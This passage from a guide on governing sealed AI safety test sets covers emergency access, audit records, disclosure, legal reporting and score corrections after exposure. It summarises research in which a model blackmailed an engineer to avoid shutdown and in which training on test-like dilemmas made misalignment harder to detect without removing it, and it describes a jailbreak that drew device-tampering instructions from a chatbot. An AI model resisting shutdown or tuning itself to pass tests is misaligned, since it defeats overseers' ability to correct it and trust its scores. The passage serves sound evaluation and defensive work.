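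### If approval takes too long

The developer had the failure category from the start and blocked most of the attacks within an hour. The first approval came five hours after the first warning, which may seem slow to anyone who has worked in an emergency department, but a slow decision about sealed items does much less harm if the lower levels of access need no decision.

Paperwork is more likely than the decision-makers to delay access, as happened in Google's enclave pilot. The custodian should therefore sign the access agreement, register the readers and approve the reading room's software before the first test.

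The deciders must also be reachable. Suppose each of the three can be reached within an hour 90 percent of the time. A rule that needed all three would work on only 73 percent of occasions. Needing two of three raises this to about 97 percent, or roughly one failure in 36 emergencies. If each decider also has an on-call deputy who is just as reachable, failures drop to about one in 3,400. The real failure rate would be higher, because these figures assume that people are unavailable independently of each other, and several may be away at once on holidays such as New Year's Eve.

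A deputy should hold a copy of the principal's share. If the deputy held a different share, the two could open an item without anyone outside their office. The drawback of copying is that a thief could find each share in two places instead of one.

Custodians should rehearse the whole procedure without warning, perhaps twice a year, using dummy items and keys. Each holder should also confirm that they still have their real key share. The software that Trask and colleagues used in that pilot lets each side upload a mock model or benchmark, so part of a rehearsal could run on the same system as the real procedure. A rehearsal in which nobody answers is still useful if the custodian then changes the rota.

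### If exceptions become routine

Hospital experience gives good reason to worry that exceptions will become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large to audit, and many of the reasons in it were ready-made or uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. About 45 percent of all users had done so.

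The same problem occurs with the electronic drug cabinets used in many hospitals. Nurses can override these cabinets in an emergency, without waiting for a pharmacist to check the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, describes frequent overrides that were not urgent. Its suggested causes include confusion about which overrides the hospital allows, too little training, and queues at the cabinet.

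Several of these causes amount to a slow or unclear normal route. A custodian can improve that route by writing look-alikes for each family of prompts before running the test. Engineers who can get a look-alike in ten minutes have less reason to press for the original.

The review also mentions asking nurses for a clinical reason for each override, but Rostad and Edsberg's log shows how easily stated reasons become a formality. A custodian will probably get far fewer requests than a hospital, perhaps a handful a year, so it can require a written explanation for each and read them all. The informative reasons Rostad and Edsberg found pointed to needs the hospital could have met without exceptions, and a custodian could go through its old requests to look for similar needs.

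Custodians should also publish the number of openings, requests, refusals and exposed items each year, along with the number of requests that nobody answered in time. This fits the approach in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which argues that a benchmark's institution should be open about who governs it and when it retires items, while keeping the live items secret.

Counting openings can also distort behaviour. A custodian that wants a low count might refuse a justified request, or send a nearly identical "look-alike" and leave it out, so the count should include look-alikes. An outside review could also be required whenever openings expose a tenth of a set within a year, a limit the medical-device custodian would reach in one weekend.

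## What to record and whom to tell

The custodian in the medical-device case disclosed 30 prompts in one weekend. A year later, anyone comparing two of the developer's models will need to know which prompts were disclosed, who read them and which models those people worked on afterwards. No published standard covers this kind of record, so the formats and deadlines below are proposals, except where a named guideline or law sets them.

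### The clinical standard for records

In a clinical trial, a source record is the first place where someone writes a fact down, such as a patient's chart. The European Medicines Agency states that source records should be "attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete". All six qualities also make sense for a record of opening a sealed test set.

An attributable entry names one person, so "the safety team approved it" is not enough, and neither is a shared login. A legible entry is one an outsider can still understand in five years, so it must include the model's version number rather than its engineers' nickname for it.

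A contemporaneous entry is written when the event happens. A duty officer who approves a disclosure at 10 p.m. on Friday should write down the reasons then, because by Monday the officer will know how the repair turned out and may remember the reasons differently. The guideline recommends an unambiguous clock such as coordinated universal time (UTC). This matters when the two sides are in different time zones, since 11 p.m. on a November Friday in San Francisco is 7 a.m. on Saturday in London.

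To keep the record original, the custodian should save the request form and the software's own list of what it sent, not just a summary written later. To keep it accurate, the custodian should check the summary against that list and explain any difference. A complete record also includes refusals and failed look-alikes, because without them nobody can tell whether the custodian tried a smaller disclosure first.

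Under the guideline, computer systems should also keep an audit trail, an automatic history of who did what. It should cover new accounts, changes to permissions and every access, and preserve the first version of an entry along with later changes. Nobody should switch it off. People may edit the trail only in rare circumstances, for example when someone has entered a participant's personal details by mistake, and they have to log the edit and the reason. Similarly, somebody will sooner or later paste a sealed prompt into the "reason" field. The custodian should delete the prompt and record who deleted it and why.

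Detailed records can expose a sealed test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of each run, including everything the model received and produced. For a sealed test, those logs contain every prompt, so encrypting the test does little good if the logs are left on a shared drive. The logs need the same protection as the test items, and the record of an opening should refer to items by number without quoting them.

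### A specimen record

Clinical code-break records are short. Hopper, Babl and colleagues (2011), in *A double blind, randomised placebo controlled trial of topical 2% viscous lidocaine*, planned to record who asked for each code-break, when and why. Their trial tested a numbing gel on children with painful mouth infections and lasted 90 minutes per child, so there was little else to follow up. An exposed test item can affect scores for years, so its record has to be kept up to date.

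The table shows what the custodian might have written in the medical-device case. The dates and model numbers are invented, and a real record would give people's names.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Times (UTC) | Request: Friday 6 November 2026, 21:00. Approvals: Friday 22:00 and Saturday 14:00 |
| Requester | The developer's registered safety lead, identity confirmed by call-back |
| Approvers | Duty officer and outside specialist, both times |
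| Ground | Dangerous failure in a deployed model: usable instructions for tampering with medical devices |
| Planned action | Rebuild the filter for character strings |
| Alternatives tried | Failure category and summary, sent Friday 17:00. Block on questions about medical-device software, which stopped 80 of 120 failing prompts. Look-alikes, none of which worked. Shutdown until Monday, rejected because hospitals use the chatbot |
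| Items and parts disclosed | 5 prompts on Friday and 25 on Saturday, by item number. No grading rules |
| Readers | Three named engineers, with session logs |
| Models | Under repair: version 17. In training on 6 November: versions 18 and 19 |
| Later use | Filter only, according to the developer's signed statement. Next statement due in May 2027 |
| Rechecks | First: 40 of 120 prompts got through. Second: 9 of 10. Third: reserved for the finished filter |
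| Item status | 30 exposed, 10 closely related and therefore weakened, 260 unaffected |
| Effect on scores | The original result (120 failures in 300) stands for version 17 before repair. Later scores on hold |
| Closure | Access ended Monday 9 November, 22:00. Record open until the third recheck and the revised scores are in |

The list of readers should include anyone who saw the text, even briefly, such as a manager who looked over an engineer's shoulder. It should also include any AI tool that received the text, such as a coding assistant that an engineer pasted a sealed prompt into.

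The entry on models in training is easy to leave out, and only the developer can supply it. Version 17 was finished before anyone read the prompts, so its original score is sound. Versions 18 and 19 were still in training, so the work of people who had read the prompts could influence them. If the developer wants to keep its training schedule confidential, it can use arbitrary ID numbers here too, as long as each model has the same number in every record.

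"Later use" is the weakest entry because the custodian has to rely on the developer's word. A signed statement every six months doesn't prove much, but it obliges a named person to ask the engineers. It also makes a false answer harder to pass off as an oversight.

Under the guideline, anyone who corrects an error in trial data should be identifiable, give a reason and support it with records from around the time of the original entry. So if the record lists three engineers but the session logs show that a fourth joined the screen-share on Saturday afternoon, the custodian should add a dated correction that cites the logs and leave the original "three" visible.

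Under the guideline, the law or the sponsor determines how long an investigator keeps trial records, and the investigator should tell the sponsor who is responsible for them. A custodian could keep the record of an opening until five years after anyone last cites scores from the test. It should also name somebody to look after the record, since small evaluation organisations may close or merge long before then.

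### A log that reveals changes

A custodian that controls its own log could change an entry during a dispute, for example by reducing the number of disclosed prompts from 30 to 20. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so hiding a change to an old entry would require recomputing every later hash.

A toy hash simple enough to check by hand shows how this works. For each entry, 7 times the number of prompts is added to 3 times the previous hash, and the new hash is the remainder after dividing that sum by 101. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 0.

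| Entry | Previous hash | Sum | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened 5 prompts | 0 | 35 + 0 = 35 | 35 |
| 2. Opened 25 prompts | 35 | 175 + 105 = 280 | 78 |
| 3. Marked 30 prompts as exposed | 78 | 210 + 234 = 444 | 40 |

If someone later changes the first entry to 3 prompts, its hash becomes 21. The second entry still contains 35, so the two no longer match. A careful forger would recalculate the rest of the chain, which gives 36 for the second entry and 15 for the third. The chain is then consistent again, but anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 40, will know that the log has changed.

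The protection therefore depends on someone other than the custodian having the latest hash. The custodian could send it to the other two deciders after every entry, or publish it. As with hashed test items, each entry should include a random number so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents by hashing the guess.

The toy hash is easy to fool, because an entry of 106 prompts also hashes to 35. For a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody has published a practical way to find such a substitute.

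An intact chain does not prove that the log is true or complete. A reader may have photographed the screen. The duty officer may have entered a false reason, which the software hashes like any other. The worst case is an employee who emails a prompt to a friend at the developer and logs nothing, because the chain stays intact.

The custodian can make it harder to open items without logging them by linking the log to the split key. Each key holder would release a share only after receiving the hash of a new log entry that names the item. One careless employee could then no longer open a stored item without a record, because that would take two dishonest key holders.

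A separate log of the items the developer receives, kept by the developer, would also help. An auditor could compare it with the test holder's log and find an opening that one side left out. The comparison would miss an opening that both sides left out, and both may want to leave it out. Epoch AI and OpenAI each knew who could see the FrontierMath problems for about two months before the public did.

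### Whom to tell, and when

The custodian should tell people in the order in which they could be misled or could do something useful.

| Who | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian, if someone else disclosed the item | At once | Everything |
| Other evaluators who use the same test | Next working day | Which items are exposed, and to which developer |
| Other developers with scores on the test | Within 7 days | How many items a competitor saw, when and on what ground |
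| The public, beside the score | Within 14 days | The date, the number of items and the models affected |
| The public, in the developer's safety report | The next report on any affected model | The same, with the score from before the opening |

The first deadline closely follows clinical practice. An investigator who breaks the code must promptly explain it to the sponsor, and Hopper and colleagues wanted doctors to discuss the emergency with the principal investigator beforehand if possible, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous failure late at night should likewise try to reach the custodian's duty officer before sending a prompt to anyone.

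The second deadline is modeled on EMPIRIKAL, the kidney transplant trial, whose code-break service reports each request to the trials office on the next working day. An evaluator who hears later than that might test the developer's new model on exposed prompts and publish the result before learning of the exposure.

The seven-day limit for telling other developers has a weaker basis. Seven days is also the limit for reporting a fatal or life-threatening suspected drug reaction to the regulator, but that rule protects patients, while competitors mostly have an interest in fair comparison. A week gives the engineers some time to finish the repair before competitors hear of it. It is also soon enough to stop competitors from buying advertisements based on a ranking that is no longer reliable.

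Competitors sometimes need a safety warning well before the notice about the opening, because a string of characters that defeats one chatbot may defeat others. The custodian can run the 40 prompts on every other model it has permission to test. If a model fails, the custodian can tell its developer the failure category the same evening.

Trial reports offer a partial precedent for telling the public. The guideline allows changes to trial data after unblinding only in exceptional circumstances, and the sponsor has to describe them in the trial report, along with any departure from the planned analysis. But a trial usually has one main report at the end, while a leaderboard shows scores all year, and few people who look up a score will read a long safety report. The custodian should therefore put a note next to the score, such as "The developer saw 30 of the 300 prompts on 6 and 7 November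 2026. Scores for its later models may be too favourable."

After replacing the exposed prompts, the custodian should give the test a new version number. The International Network recommends a numbering scheme in which the first digit changes when the design changes significantly, so that readers can trace each result to the exact test used. Replacing a tenth of the items probably qualifies, so version 1.0.0 would become 2.0.0.

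Public notices could discourage developers from asking for access even when people are in danger, which would be a serious drawback. But the notice can state why access was granted, and a company that asked for five prompts because its chatbot was endangering patients has a respectable explanation. A company that wants the prompts but objects to the notice may care more about its score than about the danger. The access agreement should make publication a condition of access.

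### What may stay secret, and for how long

A public notice can show attackers where to try, for example by disclosing that the developer is repairing a failure involving insulin pumps. The custodian therefore needs to be able to withhold some details, with a time limit on each so that none stays secret permanently.

The number of items and the date of the opening reveal almost nothing, so they should be delayed by no more than 14 days. The failure category can be withheld until the repair passes its last recheck or until 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. A 90-day period is common in software security. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives software makers that long to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. If the chatbot is still unsafe after 90 days, the deciders could extend the delay once, in writing.

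The text of the prompts should stay secret at least until the custodian retires them, and working attacks may have to stay secret permanently. The readers' names also belong only in the private record, where an auditor can see them, because three people who know 30 ways to tamper with medical devices could become targets for bribery or threats.

Readers of the notice should at least know that something is missing. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact parts of their published safety documents to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A custodian could sensibly adopt the same rule for its notices.

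A custodian can also publish information about the test that doesn't reveal the items. NIST suggests that evaluators who cannot share records of what a model did can still share the settings of the run and how they checked those records for cheating. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), includes an optional signed list of hashes for the items in a dataset. A custodian could publish such a list, adding a random number to each item before hashing it, and mark the exposed items. When the custodian released the retired items, outsiders could check that it had marked the right ones.

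### Whether existing rules require a report

None of the main official texts appears to require anyone to report an opening as such. The laws and the European code apply to companies that develop or provide AI models, so a custodian that only holds a test has no duties under them. These texts change often, and both sides should check the current wording before relying on it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test. A developer would find this hard to demonstrate if its own engineers had read the prompts it relied on.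 It would therefore have good reason to mention that the test set was opened when it documents the evaluation, though this falls short of a duty to notify anyone.

The same chapter, as published in July 2025, has developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious incidents include a death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and a serious breach of the model's own security. An engineer reading a test prompt does not count as one. If somebody followed the chatbot's instructions and a patient died, the developer would probably have to report the death and might mention the opening in its account of the response.

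SB 53 works in a similar way. As signed in September 2025, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident, and opening a sealed test set is not among them. The four are stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

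SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and this rule could matter more. A developer that advertised an improved safety score without disclosing that its engineers had seen the prompts might break it, if the test concerned a catastrophic risk. The law uses that term only for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A test about tampering with individual insulin pumps might well not qualify.

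New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Before signing, she agreed with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. Under the terms announced at the time, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Nothing in those terms suggests that disclosing a test item would count as a safety incident.

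The bill that the legislature originally passed in June 2025 went further on test records. It would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. An opening would arguably have belonged in such a record, since nobody could properly repeat the test without knowing that the developer had seen a tenth of it. Developers should check whether the amended Act still contains this requirement.

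NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The International Network based its own guidance partly on that draft. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, but not who has seen the test items.

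NIST's work on cheating does not cover early access by people, because "solution contamination" concerns what the model itself finds during a test. If an engineer reads a sealed prompt on Friday and adjusts a filter on Saturday, a check of the model's behaviour during the test would miss it.

The most suitable place for a public notice is in the draft by Amironesei and Dunietz, which provides templates for describing datasets, including test sets that are not public. The detailed version has a recommended field for incident reports and two optional fields. One is for a log of changes and the reasons for them, and the other is for the chain of custody, meaning the organisations and processes the data has passed through. A custodian could record an early opening in any of these fields, but none is specifically for reporting whether a developer has seen the items early.

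The draft lets anyone write a "profile", a version of the template for a particular use that can add fields and make them compulsory. A group of custodians could write one for sealed tests that requires a field for openings, without waiting for NIST to change the template. Any custodian that claimed to follow the profile would have to fill in that field, even if the entry was "none".

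## What early access does to the scores

The chatbot in the medical-device case passed 180 of the 300 sealed prompts, or 60 percent, before anyone at the developer had read any of them. The developer then saw 30 of the prompts that the chatbot had failed. If the developer's next model learns to pass those 30 and improves at nothing else, it will pass 210 prompts and score an inflated 70 percent.

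The obvious correction is to drop the 30 exposed prompts, but that distorts the scores too.

### Why dropping the exposed prompts misleads

When the custodian removes the 30 exposed prompts, the original, unrepaired chatbot (Model A) still has 180 passes, but out of 270 prompts instead of 300. Its score rises from 60 to 66.7 percent because it had failed all 30 of those prompts, even though nobody has changed the model. If the custodian had removed 30 prompts at random, Model A would have lost about 18 passes and 12 failures, and its score would have stayed near 60 percent.

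Suppose another company's Model B passed 190 of the 300 prompts, including 20 of the 30 that the custodian later disclosed. (A string of characters that defeats one chatbot often fails on another.) Dropping those 30 prompts removes 20 passes from B's total and none from A's.

| Prompts counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 180 passes, 60.0% | 190 passes, 63.3% |
| The 270 unexposed prompts | 180 passes, 66.7% | 170 passes, 63.0% |

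B was 3.3 points ahead and is now 3.7 points behind, though both models are the same as before.

A shorter test is also less precise, but this matters much less than the bias. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance because the test has a limited number of items. For a pass rate *p* on *n* items it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.8 points for A on 300 prompts. With 270 prompts and the same pass rate, it would be 3.0 points. Dropping the 30 prompts therefore adds only 0.2 points to the standard error, but it adds 6.7 points of bias. A bigger test doesn't remove the bias. With 3,000 prompts, the standard error would be below 1 point, but dropping 300 of A's failures would still raise its score by 6.7 points.

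B's original lead was too small to be reliable. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4 points, so a careful leaderboard maintainer would have reported a tie. But dropping the prompts favours A every time, while chance could favour either model.

If the custodian also drops the ten related prompts it marked as weakened, A scores 180 out of 260, or 69.2 percent. The test then has no character-string prompts left, so nobody can use it to check whether the developer has fixed the fault that led to the opening.

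### Which score to publish

The following rules are proposals. The custodian should keep 60 percent as Model A's score of record, the one it publishes and others should cite, because the test set was opened too late to affect that score.

LIPS, the pain trial, planned to keep unblinded patients in the analysis for a similar reason. Exposed prompts, like those patients, were selected because something had gone wrong, so leaving them out can make the result look better than it is. Many trials also publish a second analysis, limited to participants who followed the protocol, so that readers can see whether the exclusions change the result. A custodian can likewise publish scores with and without the exposed prompts.

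The comparison with clinical trials is less helpful for later models. An unblinded patient can still provide useful data, especially on outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as blood test results. But once a developer has read a prompt, it is almost useless for testing that developer's later models.

The nerve disease trial counts patients unblinded for a change of treatment as failures. A cautious custodian could likewise count every exposed prompt as a failure when scoring a later model. This gives the lowest score the model could have earned if nobody had read the prompts, and counting every exposed prompt as a pass gives the highest.

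Suppose the developer's version 18 passes all 30 exposed prompts, 200 of the other 270, and 9 of 30 new prompts from the reserve set. For simplicity, the example treats the ten weakened prompts as unaffected.

| How the custodian scores version 18 | Result |
|---|---|
| Exposed prompts counted as passes | 230 of 300, 76.7% |
| Exposed prompts dropped | 200 of 270, 74.1% |
| Exposed prompts replaced from the reserve | 209 of 300, 69.7% |
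| Exposed prompts counted as failures | 200 of 300, 66.7% |

The gap between the highest and lowest results always equals the share of the test that was exposed, which is 10 points here. The version with replacements should be the main result. If the model passed all 30 exposed prompts but only 9 of 30 new ones, that would also be a strong sign that it had learned the prompts but still had the fault.

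The custodian should then retire the 30 prompts for every developer. If only the companies that saw them stopped using them, competitors would be taking different tests, and engineers who changed jobs could take knowledge of the prompts with them. Every model that is still available should be rerun on the refreshed test. Unavailable models keep their old scores under the old version number. Retired items can stay secret. Truong and colleagues report that NIST often keeps the data from its face-recognition tests secret even after an evaluation has ended.

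### How much a model gains from items it has seen

The 70 percent figure assumes that the next model learns all 30 exposed prompts. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled experiment on how easily models learn test items. They trained small language models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million weights, and mixed copies of MATH, a public set of 5,000 competition problems, into the training text. Some models got no copies, and others got 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 3,162.

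Models trained on 10 or fewer copies scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores were nearly perfect. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2 percent of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally contribute.

The models had memorised the solutions, not learned to do the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was close to zero. Making the models choose words more randomly also cut scores, by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models but only about half for lightly contaminated ones. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

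A normal score doesn't prove that a model has never seen the test. Even a single copy of the test in the training data made almost all the models better at predicting its solutions than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could. This happened well before the models could write the solutions out.

These results are hard to apply to commercial models, which are much larger. In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also used only one benchmark, trained only one model for each setting, and mixed the test into the early, general stage of training. An engineer who had read 30 prompts would be more likely to write examples for a later stage, when a small amount of text can change a model's behaviour considerably.

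Rewording is still an easy way to check for memorised items, and a custodian could use it on most exposed prompts. It would not help in the medical-device case. The character strings stop working when anyone alters them, so the custodian would learn nothing from a pass on an altered prompt.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, provides evidence on what happens when a developer trains a model on situations similar to those in a safety test. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over three such tests.

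The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15 percent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Nearly three times as much of this material brought it down to about 1 percent.

The problem had almost disappeared on the test, but training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing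 much to reduce it.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations they had written, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This training produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much material, and the model also did best in the broader assessment. A developer that has read a sealed prompt can therefore use it well or badly. If the developer works out why the model failed, the fix may carry over to other situations, and a higher score would then be deserved.

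This is a problem for the custodian because the dilemmas used in training resembled the test without copying it, so new test items of the same kind would probably have shown the same impressive drop. In the medical-device case, the custodian could use 30 fresh character-string prompts to check whether the next model had memorised the old ones, but not whether its engineers had fixed character strings and left a dozen other disguises working. The custodian should therefore keep part of its reserve for prompts that test for the same harm by different means, and report those results separately.

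### Choosing replacements of the same difficulty

Replacements also have to be about as hard as the prompts they replace. If the custodian swapped A's 30 failures for 30 typical prompts from the set, the unrepaired model would pass about 18 of them and score 66 percent, which is almost the same error as dropping the prompts would cause.

Test designers in education have long measured the difficulty of each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends using their methods to decide which AI test items to keep or replace. In classical test theory, the simpler method, an item's difficulty is the share of models that pass it, and its discrimination is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. An item that half of all models pass may be useful if they are the stronger half, but not if they seem to be a random half.

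Item response theory goes further by fitting a curve to each item. In a common version, a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *a* is the item's discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73 percent of the time if *a* = 1 and 88 percent of the time if *a* = 2. The custodian would look for replacement items with similar values of *a* and *b*.

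But these methods need results from many models, which reserve items lack by design. The custodian can produce some by running a small batch of reserve items, on its own computers, through models whose weights anyone can download. The text then never reaches a developer, and the rest of the reserve stays untouched. Ten models would give only a rough estimate for one item, with a standard error of about 15 points if the item is of medium difficulty, though some of that error would average out over 30 items.

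Character-string prompts don't suit either method very well. The simple form of item response theory assumes that a single ability explains the results, but the difficulty of these prompts depends heavily on the model. B passed 20 of the 30 prompts that A failed, but did worse than A on the other 270.

Random assignment avoids the problem. If the custodian writes 80 character-string prompts, it can randomly assign 40 to the live test and 40 to the reserve before any model sees them. The two halves will be equally hard on average for every model, including ones that don't exist yet. The custodian has to write twice as many prompts, but doesn't need a statistical model or trial runs.

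The custodian disclosed those 30 prompts because A had failed them, and a few of those failures may have been due to chance. A might therefore pass 3 of 30 equally hard replacements without any repair, which would raise its score to 61 percent. If the developer still has the unrepaired model, the custodian should run it on the replacements too and compare the repaired model's score with that result.

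### What repeated scores give away

Suppose a developer submits 27 versions of a model without having read any of the prompts, and each version has a 60 percent chance of passing any given prompt. The best version will score about 66 percent on average, through luck alone. Publishing only that score would exaggerate the model's safety by almost as much as dropping the exposed prompts did. Real versions of one model tend to fail the same prompts, which makes the gain from luck smaller.

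A deliberate attack can raise scores further. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied contests like those on the website Kaggle, where participants submit lists of answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, an attacker can submit random guesses, keep the lists that score above 50 percent, and take a majority vote of those lists on each answer. Each kept list is only slightly better than chance, but the small advantages add up. By a rough calculation, 400 submissions would give an attacker who has never looked at a question a list that is about 57 percent correct. On new questions, the attacker would still be right only half the time.

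The Ladder method releases a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 3 points, a developer whose versions score 60, 61.3, 64 and 62 percent would see 60, 60, 63 and 63. The 64 appears as 63 because the method also rounds scores to a multiple of the margin. The developer learns about real progress but cannot tune to small fluctuations.

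With ordinary score reporting, the attack produces an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of items. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but increases the second by less than 50%.

In practice, the damage to scores may be small. "The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little sign that anyone had fitted their answers to the leaderboard. The Ladder, the paper's proposed scoring method, produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own scoring. The teams were trying to win the contest rather than break the scoring, and most AI developers probably aren't trying to break the scoring either.

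*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), describes another method, Thresholdout, which compares results on two data sets, one open to the developer and one sealed. If the results differ by less than a threshold, the method returns only the open-set result, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed-set result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

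To use this with a safety test, the developer would need some practice prompts. If a version of its model scored 64 percent on those and 63 percent on the sealed set, the developer would be told "64". If a version scored 80 percent and 62 percent, the developer might be told "61" and would have used up one of its warnings.

Neither method guarantees much for a 300-prompt test. Both proofs assume that the items are independent random draws, but safety prompts come in groups of related items. The Ladder's bound is also loose at this size. For 10 submissions and 300 items, the cube root in the bound is about 0.2, or 20 points, before multiplying by a constant that could make it larger.

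For a small test, the custodian would do better to limit the number of scores and how much each one reveals. Dwork and colleagues explain why short answers help. If the custodian replies only "passed" or "failed" three times, there are eight possible sequences of replies, so the developer can end up with at most eight final models. For any one model fixed in advance, the chance that its score on 300 independent items is off by more than 10 points is at most 0.5 percent. For the model the developer ends up with, the chance is at most eight times that, or 4 percent. Three exact scores out of 300 allow about 27 million sequences, which is too many for the same argument to give any guarantee.

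The custodian in the medical-device case agreed to three rechecks and reported only how many prompts got through. That was reasonable, but reporting only whether the filter worked yet would have revealed even less.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, under the Ladder, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A developer, its subsidiaries and its contractors should therefore share one limit. A secure enclave like the one Trask and colleagues used also needs a limit, because it still releases scores.

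### Whether sealed tests last longer

One large comparison seems at first to suggest that sealing a test set isn't worth the effort. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer tell the best models apart. They rated 29 of them as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They advise test-makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

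Their measure divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The gap is 1 point and they calculate a standard error of 3.4 points, so the ratio, *R*, is 0.30. They convert *R* into an index, e^(−*R*²), which comes to 0.92 out of a possible 1.

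That standard error is unusually large because the formula uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. When they checked the effect of this choice, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category. The order is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

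The evidence on secrecy is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if sealing halved the risk of saturation, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four were saturated, which would make the private group look no better than the public one. The study is also observational, and test-makers may have sealed some benchmarks because they expected developers to compete hard on them.

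Saturation is a different problem from contamination. A sealed mathematics test saturates when the best models have all become good at mathematics, and its scores are still accurate. A contaminated test can still produce clearly different scores for different models, but those differences can reflect how many of the questions each company saw. Sealing protects the meaning of a score but was never likely to stop models from improving, so the study is a weak argument against sealing.

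The study gives custodians a reason to plan for replacing a test even if they never open it early. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The study found that 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those older than five, though the age trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the saturation index includes the number of items.

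Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets of items and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test. A custodian that follows this advice needs a reserve large enough for both routine rotation and emergencies. If the custodian in the medical-device case replaces a fifth of its 300 prompts each year, it needs 60 new ones annually. The weekend's opening would require 40 more, including replacements for the weakened prompts, and all 40 would have to contain character strings.

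## Leaks and other unauthorised access

The access procedure starts with a request to see a sealed item, but many items are opened without one. An employee may attach the wrong file to an email, test items may turn up in training data, or the model under test may find the answers. In clinical trials, staff document and assess accidental unblinding the same way as any other unblinding, and a custodian could adopt the same rule. The custodian would fill in the usual record, write "none" under approvers, and treat the items as exposed even if nobody meant to expose them. This rule and the breach response below are proposals.

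### Staff errors

Suppose an employee of the custodian in the medical-device case accidentally sends the developer a spreadsheet of 60 sealed prompts instead of an invoice. She notices within ten minutes and asks the recipient, a lawyer, to delete it.

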